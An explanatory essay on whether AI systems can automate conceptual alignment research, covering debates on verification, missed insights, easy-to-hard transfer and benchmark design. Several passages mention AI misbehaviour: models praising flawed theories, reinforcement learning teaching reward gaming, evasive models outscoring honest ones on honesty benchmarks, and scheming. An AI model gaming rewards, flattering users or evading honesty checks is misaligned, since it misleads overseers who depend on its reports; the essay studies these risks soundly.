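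A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers each time. She would probably conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. To find the real explanation, she would have to ask whether one experiment measured what the experimenters thought it measured. Wentworth expects that some of the alignment experiments Carlsmith admires have the same problem. If so, people can't produce a good automated scientist mainly by rewarding experimental results, unless this also happens to make it good at noticing hidden assumptions.

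Carlsmith agrees that science needs a lot of conceptual thinking, and he agrees with Wentworth that companies will have a commercial reason to develop it, because they want AI systems that can do biology. But he says this thinking is different from conceptual research. If an AI system suggested that the molecules drift away, people could plausibly test the suggestion. This reply works for hypotheses that somebody has already proposed, but it doesn't show that an AI system will propose them.

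### Insights that an AI system misses

Wentworth's next objection applies when a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper lacks an important idea. If the system names one, the researcher can usually check it. But if it says the paper looks good, the researcher can't verify that nothing is missing. Wentworth says this already happens to him with language models, which sometimes praise a theory without mentioning a basic confusion in it. So even if a system is rewarded for insights that people can verify, they still can't tell how many it has missed.

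Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that enough training might bring out nearly everything useful. He also suggested two lower standards: that the system mentions the considerations it clearly knows about, or that it isn't much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Wentworth wasn't persuaded. He described plans that depend on an unverifiable assumption as "hope" and said that heavy reinforcement learning tends to teach systems to game the reward.

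Carlsmith answered that, if the system isn't scheming, the same difficulty arises in other fields. A company that asks an AI system for a better network architecture can test each suggestion but can't see the ones it failed to make. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and general pessimism about training isn't one. Wentworth roughly agreed. He added that if current methods can't produce good conceptual thinkers, the systems that eventually can may be so different from language models that other expectations about them are wrong too. Carlsmith accepted this as a fair point.

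The comparison with architectures has a limit, though, because missed insights matter more when people are deciding whether a system is safe than when they are trying to improve its performance. A new architecture that works is useful even if the AI system that found it overlooked a better one, whereas a safety argument can be wrong because of a single consideration that nobody raised.

People can measure some omissions. They can plant flaws or, as Feng and colleagues did with formal mathematics, use material in which experts have already found flaws. When nobody knows how many flaws there are, people can estimate the number from two independent reviews. For example, suppose one reviewer finds eight flaws in a definition, another finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws,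 there are about 12 in total, and the two reviewers missed about two.

The estimate fails if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If the six flaws the second reviewer found were all among the eight the first found, the same calculation would give a total of eight and suggest that none had been missed. Two copies of one model could easily produce this result. A person or a differently trained model would make a better second reviewer, but might still share an assumption with the first.

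Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought Carlsmith should have dropped his categories and discussed only how easy progress is to verify. In science, people who recognise a good idea early can keep collecting evidence until everyone else accepts it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't settle disputes this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the field and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that verification is what matters in the end, but he wanted to identify what makes it easy. His answer, experiments and formal methods, matters for recasting problems because those are the two things a restatement can add.

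### Training on easy tasks and hoping for transfer

Carlsmith wants to use an AI system's behaviour on questions people can judge to predict its behaviour on questions they can't. Bowkis and colleagues examine a similar hope, that training a system on an easy task will also make it good at a related hard one. In their honesty example, the easy task was predicting evaluation results and the hard one was designing an informative experiment.

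Suppose a developer trains 20 agents on the easy task and scores each one. To find out whether the agents that score well also do well on the hard task, the developer needs to score the experiments they design too. If people can't tell a good experiment from one that is merely persuasive, their mistakes will affect those scores. A strong correlation between the two sets of scores might then mean only that agents that are good at predicting evaluations are also good at persuading people. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure transfer to a task without a way to judge performance on it.

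Testing on intermediate levels of difficulty helps only partly. As in the honesty problem, a model that has learned physics and one that has learned what graders accept could do equally well at levels 1 and 2 and differ only at level 3, where nobody can grade them. Success at level 2 is therefore good evidence about level 3 only if the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, and the two steps differ in an important way because reliable grading is lost only at level 3. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem because researchers have the answers at every level.

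Bowkis and colleagues are not convinced that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make AI systems good at fuzzy ones. Some people who expect this point out that models already write well. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models directly on human feedback about it. A model's skill at writing is therefore weak evidence of its skill at tasks where human feedback is systematically wrong.

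They see two ways to justify relying on an easy task. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict when skill will transfer, or they could get better at judging the hard task. With a reliable oversight method that takes a lot of resources to run, researchers wouldn't strictly need the easy task. But training on the easy task and using the oversight method to check whether the skill had transferred might still take fewer resources.

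Experiments could start by testing whether training a model on various easy tasks helps it predict or reproduce the results of research completed after its training data ends. Older, weaker models are useful because more of the literature postdates their training data. However, these tests would show transfer only to questions that people have since answered, and some conceptual questions remain unanswered because nobody knows how to tell when they have been settled.

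### Better specifications for cheap experiments

If automated research can't tell people whether it is measuring the right thing, somebody has to work on that separately. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes between:

- empirical research, in which people or AI systems design and run experiments towards a given aim;
- conceptual research, which improves people's understanding of what the aim should be and how to reach or measure it;
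- direct alignment work, which makes particular systems more aligned, for instance by checking their training data or monitoring them during training.

Researchers usually design benchmarks and other metrics as part of an empirical project, and this is often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt classes it as conceptual research because AI systems may soon automate the rest of the project without automating metric design. Running alignment experiments requires much the same skills as running capabilities experiments, so he expects general AI progress to automate both and sees little need to speed up that automation. He concludes that people should instead prepare for plentiful experiments by better specifying what those experiments should measure or aim for.

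This is close to Africa's bottleneck claim, and it suggests a different use of people's time than Carlsmith's argument does. Carlsmith regards automating empirical research as a huge win in itself, though he doesn't argue for a particular balance between empirical and conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole alignment problem, because the resulting systems could prepare the other kinds of work. He sees the main purpose of automating empirical and direct work as keeping AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. The two positions are compatible if empirical research will be automated anyway and the open question is where extra effort would help most.

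Cotton-Barratt also warns that people may understand how to train an aligned system better than how to measure alignment. In that case, choosing the model with the best score could give a worse result than following a training process they have good reasons to trust.

For example, one developer may remove certain training tasks because it has good reason to believe they teach a model to deceive. Another may search thousands of training recipes for the highest honesty score. If the benchmark accepts evasive answers, the search could select an evasive model that scores higher than the first developer's more honest one.

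The first developer could also be wrong, and would need some way to find out. They could choose the training process by argument and use the benchmark only to look for signs of failure. Carlsmith makes the related point that checking a system against a measure of trustworthiness is quite different from training on it. The difference shrinks if the developer keeps changing the training process until the benchmark shows no problems.

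### Evidence on AI systems' conceptual ability

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) is the most direct recent test of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of unpublished papers and asked each paper's original authors to grade the results, a method they call a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Many other evaluations use narrow tasks with a score, while some send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and often inconsistent.

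They tried this with two submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

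Two cases can't establish a general limit, and stronger models have appeared since. The graders had also spent a long time on their own answers, so they were well informed but may have been less receptive to a different approach. Open-ended research also isn't always conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because experiments can settle some of it. This makes the result more discouraging for conceptual work, since the agents failed even on questions from a field with good experimental feedback.

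Chen and colleagues' agents, also running Opus 4.8, had done much better at reducing known kinds of misbehaviour, but they started with benchmarks. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves what counted as an answer. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that a good specification accounts for much of the agents' success.

No established benchmark seems to measure conceptual research ability as a whole. Cotton-Barratt lists building one as one way to help, and says that even a good idea for one would be useful. Existing tests cover parts of the work, such as rating critiques of philosophical positions or finding counterexamples to definitions. Models did poorly at finding counterexamples, but the models tested are now old.

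Personal impressions from 2025 are mixed. Carlsmith found the best models of the time better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Wentworth complained that when a model summarised a paper, it repeated the authors' account even if they had misunderstood what they had measured. Both could be right, because a model can discuss familiar positions well and still miss an unstated assumption. Newer models may have improved at either.

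A benchmark would need a way to check answers, which conceptual research lacks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project, cutting them off partway through, and comparing how well agents and people continue the project from there. This would test decisions such as which result to follow up, and the rest of the record would provide some evidence about which decisions were good. But an agent that made a better choice than the original team could get a low mark for it. Expert graders could correct some of these cases, though agents trained on the graders' marks might learn the graders' preferences along with their standards.

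### Dividing the work today

For now, this evidence supports a division of labour much like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe for the early stages of automation. AI agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor models for misbehaviour, while people choose the targets, decide how far the results apply outside the experiment and combine them into an overall safety assessment.

People can't simply delegate everything that looks technical. An agent searching for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what the model does. Each choice may seem minor, but together they can determine the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to flag their important decisions so that people can review those first. An agent may fail to identify some of these decisions, so people should also check some of the work it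 didn't flag.

AI systems can already help with the conceptual part by proposing definitions, counterexamples and objections that people can examine. For the honesty question, a person might decide that misleading silence counts as dishonest. Agents could then write hundreds of test cases, look for behaviour that the definition fails to cover, and run the experiments. Finding no further gaps would be weak evidence that none existed, especially if all the agents were copies of one model. People would still decide whether to let the model's reports replace human review.

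Nobody has shown which way of combining people and agents works best. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving teams of non-experts and agents research problems that have been solved but are new to the agents, and varying how the teams divide and review the work. Those experiments could show whether people should hand over more of the conceptual work to agents, at least on problems with known answers.
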